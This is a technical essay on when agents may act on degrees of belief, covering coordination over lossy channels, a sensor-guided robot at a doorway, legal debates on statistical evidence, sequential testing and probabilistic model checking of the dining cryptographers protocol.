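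| Degree of belief of at least | Guaranteed share of the runs in which the agent acts | Alice's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90% | 99.1% |
| 0.95 | 80% | 99.1% |
| 0.98 | 50% | 99.1% |
| 0.99 | no guarantee | 99.1% |

Alice does much better than the limit requires, but other agents come close to it. An agent that acts with a degree of belief of 0.89 in 9% of cases and with certainty in the rest has a success rate of 0.9901, and its degree of belief reaches 0.90 in 91% of cases. The last row of the table also explains the agent with the ordinary and special messages. If the required degree of belief equals the success rate, ε equals the failure rate, so δ has to be 1 and there is no guarantee of how often the agent reaches that degree of belief.

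Setting δ = ε gives the result that Zamir and Moses named their paper after. If an agent has a success rate of 1 − ε², then when it acts, its degree of belief that the condition holds is at least 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − ε. The agent "probably approximately knows" that the condition holds. Because ε is the square root of the permitted failure rate, the guarantee is weak for moderate requirements and strong for strict ones. A success rate of 0.95 guarantees only a degree of belief of about 0.78 in at least 78% of cases, while a success rate of 0.9999 guarantees 0.99 in at least 99% of cases. At a success rate of exactly 1, the agent must be certain every time it acts. This is the probabilistic counterpart of Moses's theorem that if a condition must always hold when an agent acts, the agent must know that it holds.

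The theorems apply to any protocol, including one whose program contains no mention of belief. So if an engineer establishes that a program succeeds in 99.99% of the cases in which it acts, its inputs nearly always contained strong evidence for acting when it did. However, the prior has to be the true one, and the doorway example shows what happens when it isn't.

### Three rules for Alice

Since the success rate is an average, an agent can raise it by not acting when its degree of belief is lowest. Zamir and Moses therefore conclude that Alice should not fire when she hears "No". Bob never fires in those runs, so she loses no joint firings, and the success rate rises from 0.99 to 0.99/0.991, or 0.99899.

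She could be stricter still and fire only when she hears "Yes". Then she never fires without Bob. The figures below are for runs with go = 1, and Bob follows the same protocol throughout.

| Alice fires | Her action rate | Success rate when she fires | Both fire | Alice fires alone | Bob fires alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always | 100% | 99% | 99% | 1% | never |
| unless she hears "No" | 99.1% | 99.899% | 99% | 0.1% | never |
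| only if she hears "Yes" | 89.1% | 100% | 89.1% | never | 9.9% |

The third rule has the highest success rate, but it is also the rule under which Alice and Bob most often fail to coordinate. Bob fires whenever at least one of Alice's messages reaches him, which happens in 99% of runs. In a tenth of those runs, his "Yes" gets lost, so Alice doesn't fire and Bob fires alone. The requirement covers only the runs in which Alice fires, so it excludes all these failures.

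Under the second rule, once Bob has heard from Alice, he knows that she will fire, because he is about to answer "Yes" and she holds her fire only after a "No". Under the third rule, Alice is certain when she fires that Bob will too, but his degree of belief that she will fire is only 0.9, the probability that his answer gets through. If both agents had to satisfy a belief requirement with θ = 0.95, Bob could never fire under the third rule. If he sends "Yes" twice, his degree of belief rises to 0.99 and he fires alone in just under 1% of runs. No number of repetitions brings this to zero, for the same reason that the two generals can never be certain of attacking together.

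With θ = 0.95, a belief requirement on Alice forbids firing after a "No" but permits it after silence, so she can use the second rule. With θ = 0.995, it also forbids firing after silence, because her confidence of 0.99 is too low, which leaves only the third rule. A designer who raised θ from 0.95 to 0.995 to make the system safer would therefore increase the share of runs in which Bob fires alone from zero to 9.9%. A success-rate requirement with θ = 0.995 would still permit the second rule, because Alice's certainty after a "Yes" offsets her slight doubt after silence, giving a success rate of 0.99899.

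But this averaging is also the main objection to a success-rate requirement. Under the first rule, Alice fires in some runs in which she is certain to fail, and her successes in other runs make up for them. Sometimes this is acceptable, for instance if a lone shot only wastes ammunition and the designer cares about the total. It isn't acceptable for a judge, because 99% of a court's convictions could be correct while the rest included defendants the judge was certain were innocent when she convicted them. A designer can also impose both requirements, with a moderate θ for each action and a higher one for the success rate. Alice's second rule, for example, satisfies a belief requirement with θ = 0.95 and a success-rate requirement with θ = 0.998.

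In either case the designer has to specify whose actions count. If the damage comes from anyone firing alone, the designer needs to keep the sum of the last two columns low. That sum is 1% for the first rule, 0.1% for the second and 9.9% for the third.

### How small the failures can get

Researchers have since studied how low the failure rate can go when messages get lost at random. In *Coordination Through Stochastic Channels* (2025), Fraigniaud, Patt-Shamir and Rajsbaum studied Alice and Bob, who each start with a 0 or a 1 and must decide on a value after a fixed number of rounds. If they start with the same value, both must decide on it. In every round, each sends the other one message, which gets lost with probability q.

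If messages are more likely to arrive than not, the best rule for one round is to decide 1 if you know of a 1, and 0 otherwise. When the two start with different values, the one with the 1 keeps it, and the other switches to 1 if the message arrives. They disagree only if that message gets lost, which has probability q. If they repeat the rule for r rounds, starting each round with the values they decided in the last, the probability of disagreement falls to q to the power r. Fraigniaud and colleagues proved that no deterministic protocol does better. With q = 0.1, the minimum is 0.1 after one round, 0.01 after two and 0.001 after three. Alice's second rule in the firing squad also fails with probability 0.001, because it fails only if all three messages get lost.

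If most messages get lost, a better rule is that each adopts the other's value if they receive it and otherwise keeps their own. When exactly one message arrives, the recipient switches, the sender doesn't, and they agree. They disagree if both messages arrive, which is rare, because they then swap values. They also disagree if neither arrives, because both keep their own. The probability of disagreement is therefore (1 − q)² + q². With q = 0.9 this is 0.82, slightly better than the 0.9 under the first rule.

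*Consensus with Stochastic Broadcast* (2026), by the same group, shows that repeating the best one-round rule is no longer the best strategy when there are more than two agents. In its model, each agent's message reaches either all the others or none of them. The paper also gives the exact optimum for three agents and one round. If messages arrive with probability at least 2/3, the best rule is "decide 1 unless you know of no 1". At lower probabilities, each agent should follow the majority of the values it has seen and, in a tie, decide against its own value.

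Both papers look for the smallest probability of disagreement that holds for every combination of starting values. Like the guarantee for a primality test, this success-rate guarantee needs no prior over the inputs. It does not describe what an agent believes when it decides. Neither does Lehnherr and Rajsbaum's analysis of randomised coordinated attack, although it uses a formal language of knowledge. In that language, probabilities belong to the system as a whole rather than to individual agents, so nothing in it corresponds to Alice's 0.99 confidence after silence.

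Accepting a small failure rate can also save time. Livshits and Moses (2023), in *Probable Approximate Coordination*, studied agents who must act in a fixed order after an event such as a fire alarm, though they may act simultaneously. Messages always arrive eventually, but their delays are random and unbounded. To guarantee the order, each agent must wait for a message from the one before, so that it knows its predecessor has acted. With 99 agents and an average delay of one second per message, this chain takes about 99 seconds.

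Alternatively, a supervisor can notify all 99 at once. Every message arrives within about 11.5 seconds with probability 0.999, so if the agents share a clock, they can all act at 12 seconds. Livshits and Moses found that this is exponentially faster than the chain for large numbers of agents. A version for agents without a shared clock, who must first approximately synchronise their own clocks, is still roughly quadratically faster.

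An agent that acts at 12 seconds doesn't know that the others have received the message. Its degree of belief that all 98 of them have is (1 − e⁻¹²)⁹⁸, or about 0.9994, regardless of when its own message came. Each agent therefore satisfies a belief requirement with θ = 0.999 in an eighth of the time that knowledge would take. Raising the threshold takes little extra time, since every further 2.3 seconds of waiting reduces the remaining doubt by a factor of ten.

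## The doorway: how the prior and the threshold decide the verdict

The agents in the fire-alarm example become more confident by waiting, while the robot at the door does so by taking readings. The number of readings it needs depends on the prior and the threshold θ.

The *odds* of a fact are its probability divided by the probability of its opposite, so a prior of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the door is clear. Each "clear" reading multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.10 = 9.5, the ratio of its probabilities at a clear door and at a blocked one. This factor is the reading's *likelihood ratio*. A "blocked" reading divides the odds by 0.90/0.05 = 18. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. With prior p, the log-odds after n "clear" readings are

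ln(p / (1 − p)) + n × ln 9.5,

where ln 9.5 is about 2.25. A threshold of 0.99 corresponds to log-odds of ln 99, or about 4.60.

| Prior | Log-odds before looking | Still needed for θ = 0.99 | "Clear" readings required | Degree of belief then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 4.60 | 3 | 0.9988 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 2.40 | 2 | 0.9988 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |

Small changes in the prior can change how many readings the robot needs. One reading is enough if the prior is at least about 0.9125, and two are enough if it is at least about 0.523. With a prior of 0.5, two readings raise the probability to 0.98904, just below the threshold, so the robot has to look a third time.

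### Passing without looking

The belief requirement lets a robot with a prior of 0.99 drive through without looking, but stops one that started at 0.5 and has read "clear" twice. Lawyers and philosophers have long debated the similar question of whether a court may find against someone on *bare statistical evidence*, meaning figures about a group the person belongs to and nothing specific to that person.

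Ross, in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, retells a standard example in which 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard and nobody can tell who the innocent one is. Each prisoner is guilty with probability 0.99. A court with θ = 0.99 could convict all hundred while knowing that one was innocent. The common view is that the court should convict none of them.

A low probability of guilt can't explain that view, because courts accept other evidence that is no more reliable. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two lawsuits over harm caused by a bus. In one, a witness who is right about 70% of the time identifies the bus as a Blue Bus Company bus. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts typically rely on the witness but not on the market share, although the chance of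 error is the same.

The explanation they explore is *sensitivity*. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it if it were false. Take two lottery tickets, each with a one-in-a-million chance of having won. The owner of one knows only the odds. The other ticket had better odds at first, but its owner has since checked the numbers in a newspaper, which very occasionally misprints them. Most people say that only the newspaper reader knows that the ticket lost. If that ticket had won, the newspaper would almost certainly have printed its numbers, whereas the other owner would have believed their ticket had lost even if it had won. A robot that passes on its prior alone is like the owner who knows only the odds. If the door had been blocked, the robot would still have had the same 0.99 and driven into the door, while a robot that looked would have read "blocked" nine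 times out of ten.

Sarah Moss gives another diagnosis in her book *Probabilistic Knowledge*, where she argues that a degree of belief can itself be knowledge. MacFarlane (2019), in *On Probabilistic Knowledge*, summarises her view using the example of a rodeo at which 60% of the audience climbed the fence to avoid paying. The organisers are justified in believing to degree 0.6 that a given spectator, Elwood, climbed it. But Moss holds that they don't know he is 0.6 likely to have done so, because they can't rule out that he is an exception to the statistics. In her account, their justification alone isn't enough to sue him.

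MacFarlane finds this hard to reconcile with the principle that people can know only what is true. Someone who has tossed a fair coin and not yet looked should know that it is 0.5 likely to have landed heads. After looking, they will know that it is not 0.5 likely. These claims contradict each other, so anyone who claims to know the first must expect their own later, better-informed belief to be false.

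The demand for knowledge also arises outside courts. Hawthorne and Stanley, in *Knowledge and Action*, hold that people should treat something as a reason for acting only if they know it. They argue that a doctor who uses a needle without knowing it to be safe is negligent on the face of it, even if the doctor was very confident and the needle turned out to be safe. The post *Should one act only upon what one knows?* objects that people often can't know which option is best and have to weigh the chances against the possible harms.

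Hawthorne and Stanley answer this with the example of a driver at a fork in the road, who may turn left because the restaurant is more likely to be there. She doesn't know that the restaurant is on the left, so her reason can only be that it probably is, provided she knows that probability claim. By the same argument, the robot may pass without looking if it knows that the door is clear with probability 0.99. The dispute is then about the prior rather than about whether the door is clear.

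Other writers defend acting on statistics directly. Ross discusses workers who developed mesothelioma, an often fatal disease, after several employers had negligently exposed them to asbestos. A popular medical theory at the time held that a single fibre could cause the disease. On that theory, one employer had caused each worker's illness, but nobody could prove which. Insisting on individual evidence would have left these workers without compensation, and in a series of cases beginning with *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* the courts made exceptions to the usual rules of proof. Ross argues that refusing to act can also be unjust. Krauss (2022), in *Statistical Evidence*, argues that statistics are sufficient evidence for criminal convictions as well as civil liability.

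Even Enoch, Spectre and Fisher don't think the law should care about sensitivity for its own sake. They base their case against bare statistics on incentives. If a verdict rests on figures about a group, it will be the same whatever the individual did, so the threat of punishment gives that individual less reason to obey the law. In *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* (2021), they criticize requiring knowledge in law as "knowledge fetishism".

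Denying that statistics can ever give knowledge may also mean denying that we know much about the future. Rothschild and Spectre's *At the threshold of knowledge* discusses an example by Cian Dorr and colleagues in which someone flips up to 1,000 fair coins in order and stops at the first heads. The last coin gets flipped only if the other 999 all land tails. Dorr and colleagues argue that if we don't know that this coin will stay unflipped, we know very little about the future, because ordinary predictions carry small risks of the same kind. Rothschild and Spectre doubt that much of our knowledge of the future resembles a series of coin tosses.

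A door has no incentives and can't be wrongfully convicted, so the arguments about fairness and deterrence don't apply to the robot. The worry that this particular door is an exception still applies, because the 0.99 figure describes doors in general and only looking provides evidence about this one.

### When the prior is wrong

Suppose half the doors in the building are blocked, but the robot's prior that a door is clear is 0.9. After two "clear" readings, its degree of belief is 0.9988, and it passes. A clear door produces two such readings with probability 0.9025 and a blocked one with probability 0.01. Since the two kinds of door are equally common, the robot's success rate is 0.9025/0.9125, or 0.989. About 11 in 1,000 of its passages are unsafe, compared with the roughly one in 1,000 it expects. The robot's average degree of belief matches its success rate, as Alice's did, only if its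 prior is correct.

The three robots from the earlier table do very differently in this building:

| Robot's prior | "Clear" readings before it passes | Its degree of belief | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.9988 | 0.9988 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.9988 | 0.989 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

Each reading multiplies both the true odds and the robot's odds by 9.5, so the robot with a prior of 0.9 always overstates the odds ninefold. But the actual risk shrinks with each reading, whereas a robot that doesn't look is exposed to the full error in its prior. This is a practical reason to look that doesn't depend on any theory of knowledge.

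Looking also gives the robot a chance to discover a mistaken prior from its readings, instead of only by crashing. If 90% of doors are clear, 86.5% of its first readings should be "clear", but if only half are clear, 52.5% should be. A few dozen doors are enough to tell these rates apart.

### When the readings repeat each other

Multiplying by 9.5 for every reading also assumes that the sensor's errors are independent. Suppose a software fault makes the second reading a copy of the first. The robot calculates a 0.9988 probability that the door is clear, but the correct probability is still 0.988. Each further copy widens the gap. After ten "clear" readings, nine of them copies, the robot puts the chance of a blocked door at about one in 54 billion, when it is still about one in 87.

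The same thing can happen with a sensor that works as designed. Suppose a tenth of all blocked doors are glass, and the sensor always misses those and always detects the rest. It then misses one blocked door in ten, which matches its specification, and a test with a single reading per door would reveal nothing wrong. But the sensor will report "clear" every time it reads a blocked glass door, so further readings provide no protection.

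Partial dependence causes a smaller error. If the second reading is a copy half the time and independent otherwise, a second "clear" multiplies the odds by (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95)/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10), which is about 1.77. The robot's degree of belief should then be 0.993. That still meets a threshold of 0.99, but 0.66% of its passages are unsafe, more than five times the rate it assumes. A second sensor of a different kind would help more than a third reading from this one, as long as the two sensors don't misread the same doors.

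### Requiring θ under every prior in a set

A designer who doesn't trust any single prior can choose a set of priors and let the robot pass only if its degree of belief reaches θ under all of them. Each prior then corresponds to one of Halpern and Tuttle's adversaries, which fix whatever has no agreed probability. For priors from 0.5 to 0.9 and θ = 0.99, the robot needs three "clear" readings, because it needs that many under the lowest prior.

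The drawback is that the robot turns away from more clear doors. In the table below, it makes one attempt at each door and gives up at the first "blocked" reading.

| Doors that are really clear | Rule | Action rate | Unsafe share of passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | two "clear" readings | 81.3% | 0.12% |
| 90% | three "clear" readings | 77.2% | 0.01% |
| 50% | two "clear" readings | 45.6% | 1.1% |
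| 50% | three "clear" readings | 42.9% | 0.12% |

If the prior of 0.9 was correct, the robot has given up four passages in every hundred doors to reduce risk further than θ required. But if half the doors are blocked, the robot needs the third reading to keep its success rate above 0.99.

Widening the set of priors adds few readings at first. Three are still enough if the lowest prior is 0.11, and four are needed if it is 0.02. But if the set contains every prior above zero, no number of readings is enough, because for any number there is a prior low enough to require another. The robot then never moves, just as under the knowledge rule.

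The set also has to include the actual mistake. No range of priors over doors protects against a sensor that repeats itself. The designer could add that possibility to the set, but then the robot would never pass, because with a prior of 0.5 and copied readings its probability never rises above 0.905.

### What a higher threshold costs

Suppose now that the prior of 0.9 is correct and the readings are independent. The robot may take a limited number of looks and passes as soon as its degree of belief reaches θ. Its action rates are:

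| Looks allowed | θ = 0.98 | θ = 0.99 | θ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 86.5% | 81.3% | 0% |
| 3 | 86.5% | 81.3% | 77.2% |
| 4 | 90.4% | 89.1% | 77.2% |

With one look, raising θ from 0.98 to 0.99 stops the robot altogether, because its degree of belief after a single look is never above 0.988. With two looks, the same increase lowers the action rate from 86.5% to 81.3% and the share of passages that are unsafe from 1.2% to 0.12%.

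The action rate changes in jumps because the robot can reach only a few degrees of belief. With two looks, it behaves the same way at θ = 0.989 and at θ = 0.998. At θ = 0.99, a third look changes nothing, since a robot that has read "blocked" once and "clear" twice has a degree of belief of only 0.978. A fourth look lets it recover from one "blocked" reading, and the action rate rises to 89.1%. A designer should therefore list the degrees of belief that the agent can reach before choosing a threshold.

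### Where θ comes from

Let b be the benefit of driving through a clear door, compared with staying put, and let c be the harm from driving into a blocked one. If the door is clear with probability p, the expected gain from passing is

pb − (1 − p)c.

This is at least zero exactly when p ≥ c/(b + c), so the threshold should be θ = c/(b + c). A threshold of 0.99 is right if a crash is 99 times as bad as a passage is good, and 0.95 is right if it is 19 times as bad.

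The same reasoning applies to standards of proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* traces this use of decision theory to papers by Kaplan (1968) and Cullison (1969). If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the formula sets the threshold for conviction at 10/11, or about 0.91. A review of Moss's work, published on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, suggests that courts might require "morally sufficient confidence" instead of knowledge, with the level of confidence depending on the stakes. Market-share data might then be enough to hold a company liable, even though similar figures wouldn't be enough to send someone to prison.

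The formula also accounts for one of Hawthorne and Stanley's main examples. Someone holds a ticket in a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a $5,000 prize, and sells it for a cent on the grounds that it will lose. Hawthorne and Stanley say this is absurd because the seller doesn't know that the ticket will lose. The formula rules out the sale too. Selling gains one cent if the ticket loses and costs $4,999.99 if it wins, so the threshold is 0.999998, and the probability of losing is only 0.9999. The formula can't account for another of their cases, in which the seller is offered $5 for a ticket worth $2 on average. Selling is then correct, but they still think "it will lose" is the wrong reason for it. That doesn't matter for a rule about when a robot may move, because the rule only has to get the action right.

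Since b and c vary from one action to the next, θ should vary too. If the robot is carrying something urgent and passing is worth ten times as much as usual, a crash is only 9.9 times as bad as passing is good, down from 99 times. The threshold then drops from 0.99 to about 0.91, so one "clear" reading is enough.

### Looking again at a price

The formula assumes that the robot must either pass or leave, but usually it can also look again. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem* describes how statisticians at Columbia University faced the general form of this choice during the Second World War. Abraham Wald solved it with the *sequential probability ratio test*, in which the tester multiplies the likelihood ratios of the observations as they come in and stops when the product reaches an upper or a lower boundary.

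Suppose the robot passes when the product reaches 99 and gives up when it falls to 1/99. With a prior of 0.5, these boundaries correspond to degrees of belief of 0.99 and 0.01. The robot then takes about 3.3 readings on average at a clear door and 2.5 at a blocked one. It passes about 0.14% of blocked doors and turns away from 0.28% of clear ones. A robot that always took the same number of readings would need six to get both error rates as low. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that for any test of this kind, no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

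The boundaries also give a guarantee that needs no prior. IISc's *Sequential Detection* (2016), a set of lecture notes, derives a bound under which a test with an upper boundary of 99 passes at most one blocked door in 99, however many of the building's doors are blocked. As with the primality test, this doesn't determine what share of the robot's passages is unsafe. That depends on the prior, which the same notes use to convert a threshold on belief into a boundary on the likelihood ratio. For θ = 0.99, the required ratio is 99 with a prior of 0.5, 11 with a prior of 0.9, and 1 with a prior of 0.99. The ratio is 1 before the robot looks, so a prior of 0.99 already meets the threshold.

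If each look incurs a loss, the best rule for a Bayesian agent has two thresholds on belief. The robot leaves if its degree of belief is at or below the lower one, passes if it is at or above the upper one, and looks again in between. The value c/(b + c) lies between the two thresholds, and they coincide with it only when looking isn't worth the loss. QuantEcon gives an example where either kind of error incurs a loss of 25 and each observation a loss of 1.25. The cutoff for a single forced choice would be 0.5, but when the agent can keep observing, the thresholds are 0.256 and 0.794. If the loss per observation doubles, the agent decides sooner and makes more mistakes.

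This changes the verdict on the robot with a prior of 0.99. Let c = 99b, so that the formula gives θ = 0.99. If the robot passes at once, its expected gain is 0.99b − 0.01 × 99b, which is zero. If it looks and passes only after reading "clear", its expected gain is

0.99 × 0.95 × b − 0.01 × 0.10 × 99b = 0.84b.

The robot should therefore look first unless the loss from looking exceeds 0.84b. The belief requirement permits it to pass without looking, but the losses that justify θ = 0.99 also make that a bad choice whenever the loss from looking is small. This accounts for much of the intuition against relying on statistics alone, without requiring knowledge.

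*Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) shows that acting without looking is still best for a single decision-maker if information costs too much or the belief is already extreme. For the doorway, a prior above about 0.9994 is extreme in this sense for a single look, since even a "blocked" reading would leave the robot's belief at 0.99 or higher. The robot would pass whatever the sensor showed, so the reading would be worth nothing.

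A fixed θ can be too low in some situations and too high in others. After two "clear" readings from a prior of 0.9, the robot's probability is 0.9988, well above 0.99. Passing now has an expected gain of 0.877b. Looking once more, and passing only if the reading is "clear", has an expected gain of 0.937b before subtracting anything for the look itself. If a look reduces the gain by 0.01b, a robot that passes as soon as it reaches 0.99 is acting too early. The designer could raise θ to 0.999 so that the robot looks a third time. But if the sensor breaks after the second reading, the robot can't reach the higher threshold and misses an expected gain of 0.877b. The right threshold therefore depends on whether the agent can still look and how much a look would reduce the gain.

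The lower threshold determines when the robot gives up, since θ only determines when it may pass. At a blocked door the log-odds fall by about 2.4 per reading on average, so without the lower threshold the robot would usually keep taking readings forever.

A set of priors has less obvious effects when each look uses time or other resources. Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2024), in *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, studied a decision-maker that updates every prior in a set and judges each option by the worst of them. Compared with a single-prior agent, it tends to look for too long when its uncertainty is modest. To counteract that tendency, it may stop too early when its uncertainty is high. Epstein and Ji (2017), in *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency*, solved a version of Wald's problem for agents that guard against a range of priors but keep their plans consistent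 over time. A designer who wants caution about the prior therefore has to check how that caution affects the decision to stop looking, as well as the decision to pass.

### A hundred doors

An agent with a threshold of 0.99 applies it many times. If the robot passes a hundred doors, each clear with probability 0.99 independently of the others, the probability that all hundred passages are safe is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Raising that to 99% requires each door to be clear with probability about 0.9999. With a prior of 0.9, three "clear" readings per door give a 98.7% probability that the whole route is safe, and four give 99.9%.

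Without independence, the figure can fall to zero, as it does for the prisoners, who can't all have taken part in the attack. Rothschild and Spectre point out that conjunction also fails for knowledge if knowledge requires only a probability above some threshold below 1. Hawthorne and Stanley avoid this by giving everything an agent knows probability 1, but the robot's sensor can't provide that much certainty.

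Whether a 63% chance of at least one crash is acceptable depends on how the harms combine. If each crash does 99b of harm and the robot carries on afterwards, 99 safe passages offset one crash, so θ = 0.99 is the break-even point for the whole route as well as for each door. If the first crash puts the robot out of action, the harm also includes the loss of every later passage it would have made. Suppose the robot reads "clear" twice at each of the hundred doors, so that its degree of belief is 0.9988 every time. At the first door, the other 99 are worth about 82b. A crash there does 99b + 82b = 181b of harm, and the formula gives a threshold of about 0.9945. The threshold falls as fewer doors remain, reaching 0.99 at the last one.

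## The dining cryptographers: how a model checker tests a threshold

The doorway example is small enough to check by hand. For larger systems, engineers use *model checking*. They describe the system as a finite model and the requirement as a formula, and a program determines whether the formula holds in the model. If it doesn't, the program can often produce a run that violates it. A model checker covers every run of the model, not just the ones somebody thought to test, and it doesn't need an expert to guide it, as theorem provers usually do. The main obstacle is that the number of states and runs tends to grow exponentially with the length of the description.

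Huang, Luo and van der Meyden (2011), in *Symbolic Model Checking of Probabilistic Knowledge*, extended a model checker called MCK to agents' degrees of belief. No earlier tool had combined knowledge, time and probabilities that depend on what an agent knows. MCK takes a partially observed Markov chain and a formula of the form Xᵈ φ, where Xᵈ means "after d steps". The part φ can combine facts about the current state with the knowledge and probabilities of a single agent. The belief requirement has this form:

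Xᵈ (acts implies Pr(safe) ≥ θ).

"Acts" and "safe" have to be facts about the state after d steps, such as "the robot is passing" and "the door is clear". A prediction such as "nobody will step out in the next three seconds" isn't allowed, because φ can't refer to later times. Each check covers only one moment, so a robot that may act at any of ten steps needs ten checks. Requirements with no time limit are much harder to check, and for some of them no algorithm can exist.

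MCK can also check a success-rate requirement if the modeller adds an observer whose signal never changes. After d steps this observer knows only the time, so the probability it assigns to "safe" given "acts" is the success rate at that step. MCK accepts conditional probabilities of this kind.

### Two readings by hand

For every sequence of signals and every state, MCK computes the probability that the agent receives that sequence and the system ends up in that state. Call this probability P(o₀…oₖ, s), where o₀ to oₖ are the signals and s is the state. At the start, P(o₀, s) is the prior probability of s if s gives the signal o₀, and zero otherwise. Each further step uses the previous table:

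P(o₀…oₖ₊₁, s) = sum over states t of P(o₀…oₖ, t) × Pr(t moves to s),

provided that s gives the signal oₖ₊₁. Otherwise the entry is zero. The agent's degree of belief in a fact is the sum of the entries for states where the fact is true, divided by the sum for all states.

At the door, the first "clear" reading leaves 0.855 for a clear door and 0.010 for a blocked one. The door doesn't change, so a second "clear" multiplies these entries by 0.95 and 0.10. That gives 0.81225 and 0.001, and the robot's degree of belief is 0.81225/0.81325, or 0.9988. The full table for two readings is:

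| Readings | Entry for a clear door | Entry for a blocked door | Belief that the door is clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| "clear", "clear" | 0.81225 | 0.00100 | 0.9988 |
| "clear", "blocked" | 0.04275 | 0.00900 | 0.826 |
| "blocked", "clear" | 0.04275 | 0.00900 | 0.826 |
| "blocked", "blocked" | 0.00225 | 0.08100 | 0.027 |

Suppose the robot's program ignores the first reading and passes if the second is "clear". With θ = 0.95 the check fails, and the third row is the counterexample. If the programmer changes the rule to require two "clear" readings, the check succeeds.

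### Keeping the tables small

The number of rows doubles with each reading and passes a million at twenty readings, so MCK stores its tables as *decision diagrams*. These are graphs that branch on one yes-or-no variable at a time, in a fixed order, and store identical parts only once. For example, a function of a, b and c that is true when exactly one of a and b is true has a table with eight rows. Its diagram has one branching point for a, two for b and none for c, because c makes no difference. MCK's diagrams for probabilities end in numbers, and the program can multiply or add whole diagrams without writing out the tables.

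The doorway's table compresses well because, for a clear door, the probability of a sequence depends only on how many of its readings are "clear", not on their order. A diagram for twenty readings needs 210 branching points and 21 end points, compared with 1,048,576 rows in the table. Other systems may lack such regularities. The size of the diagram also depends on the order of the variables, and finding the best order is computationally hard, so programs use rules of thumb.

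According to its 2014 manual, MCK treats two probabilities as equal if they differ by at most 10⁻¹⁰. This prevents a rounding error from failing a robot whose degree of belief is exactly 0.99 when θ = 0.99. But after ten "clear" readings, the probability that the door is blocked is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, so MCK would treat the robot's degree of belief that the door is clear as equal to 1, even though the robot doesn't know that it is clear. A designer who wants certainty needs the knowledge operator instead of a threshold of 1.

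### Who paid for dinner?

Huang and colleagues tested their algorithm on a puzzle by the cryptographer David Chaum. Three cryptographers learn that either one of them or the US National Security Agency has anonymously paid for their dinner. They want to find out whether one of them paid, without revealing who.

Each pair of neighbours tosses a coin that only those two can see. Each diner then announces whether the two coins they can see are the same or different, except that a diner who paid announces the opposite. If the agency paid, the number of "different" announcements is even, because every coin affects two announcements. If a diner paid, one announcement is reversed and the number is odd.

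Call the diners Ada, Ben and Cleo. Ada didn't pay, and both of her coins show heads. Ben announces "same" and Cleo announces "different". Ada's own announcement is "same", so there is one "different", and she knows that Ben or Cleo paid. The only coin she can't see is the one they share:

- If Ben paid, his coins are really different, so the hidden coin shows tails.
- If Cleo paid, her coins are really the same, so the hidden coin shows heads.

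If Ben and Cleo were equally likely to pay and the coin is fair, Ada gives each of them probability 1/2 of having paid. If the coin instead lands heads with probability 0.9, she gives Cleo 0.9 and Ben 0.1, or the reverse with the other pair of announcements. She would then be right nine times out of ten if she named the more likely payer.

Suppose the designers require that no other diner ever assigns a probability above 0.6 to the claim that the payer paid. The protocol meets this bound with fair coins and violates it with the biased ones. Capping the probability of "Ben paid" at 0.6 is the same as requiring a probability of at least 0.4 for "Ben didn't pay", so MCK checks it the same way as a safety requirement.

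A check that used only knowledge would have missed the problem, because Ada can't rule out either suspect as long as the hidden coin, however biased, could have landed either way. Huang and colleagues point out that a diner who assigns probability 0.999 to one suspect and 0.001 to another also considers both possible, although the secret has effectively been revealed.

They ran MCK with coins of different biases and three caps. If heads is r times as likely as tails, the highest probability another diner can assign to the payer having paid is r/(r + 1).

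| Odds of heads to tails | Highest belief about the payer | Cap of 0.5 | Cap of 0.95 | Cap of 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.5 | holds | holds | holds |
| 2 to 1 | 0.667 | fails | holds | holds |
| 20 to 1 | 0.952 | fails | fails | holds |
| 200 to 1 | 0.99502 | fails | fails | fails |

The last verdict depends on a difference of about 0.00002, which a simulation could easily miss.

Huang and colleagues also varied the prior. Suppose four diners have fair coins, and one of them is richer and more likely to pay. If the rich diner is twice as likely to pay as each of the others, another diner who learns that somebody else paid assigns a probability of 2/4 to the rich diner having paid. This just meets a cap of 0.5. If the rich diner is three times as likely to pay, the probability is 3/5, which exceeds the cap. At nineteen times, it is 19/21, or about 0.905, which exceeds even a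 cap of 0.9.

The protocol isn't at fault here, since the coins reveal nothing about which diner paid. Huang and colleagues therefore also checked a requirement, taken from earlier work by Halpern and O'Neill, that compares the diners' beliefs before and after the protocol runs. A diner who learns that another diner paid must give each suspect exactly the probability that follows from the prior and that fact alone. The protocol meets this requirement for all these priors as long as the coins are fair. This comparison is the better test of whether the protocol leaks information, because a cap on belief also depends on what the diners suspected beforehand.

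### How far the computation scales

The diagrams didn't help much with the dining cryptographers. Huang and colleagues tested the protocol with three to six diners, and the running time grew roughly exponentially with the number of diners. It grew faster for checking probabilities than for checking knowledge alone.

Their other example, *oblivious transfer*, went much better. Alice holds two secret messages. Bob wants to read one without her learning which, and she wants him to learn nothing about the other. In a protocol by Ronald Rivest, a trusted third party first gives Alice two random strings and gives Bob one of them, along with a bit d that identifies it. Bob combines d with his choice and sends Alice the result, which determines which string she uses to scramble each message. She sends him both scrambled messages, and his string unscrambles only the one he chose.

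MCK verified three properties:

1. Bob gives probability 1 to having received the message he asked for.
2. Alice gives equal probabilities to his two possible choices.
3. Bob considers no possible value of the other message more likely than another. The researchers tested one pair of values and relied on symmetry for the rest.

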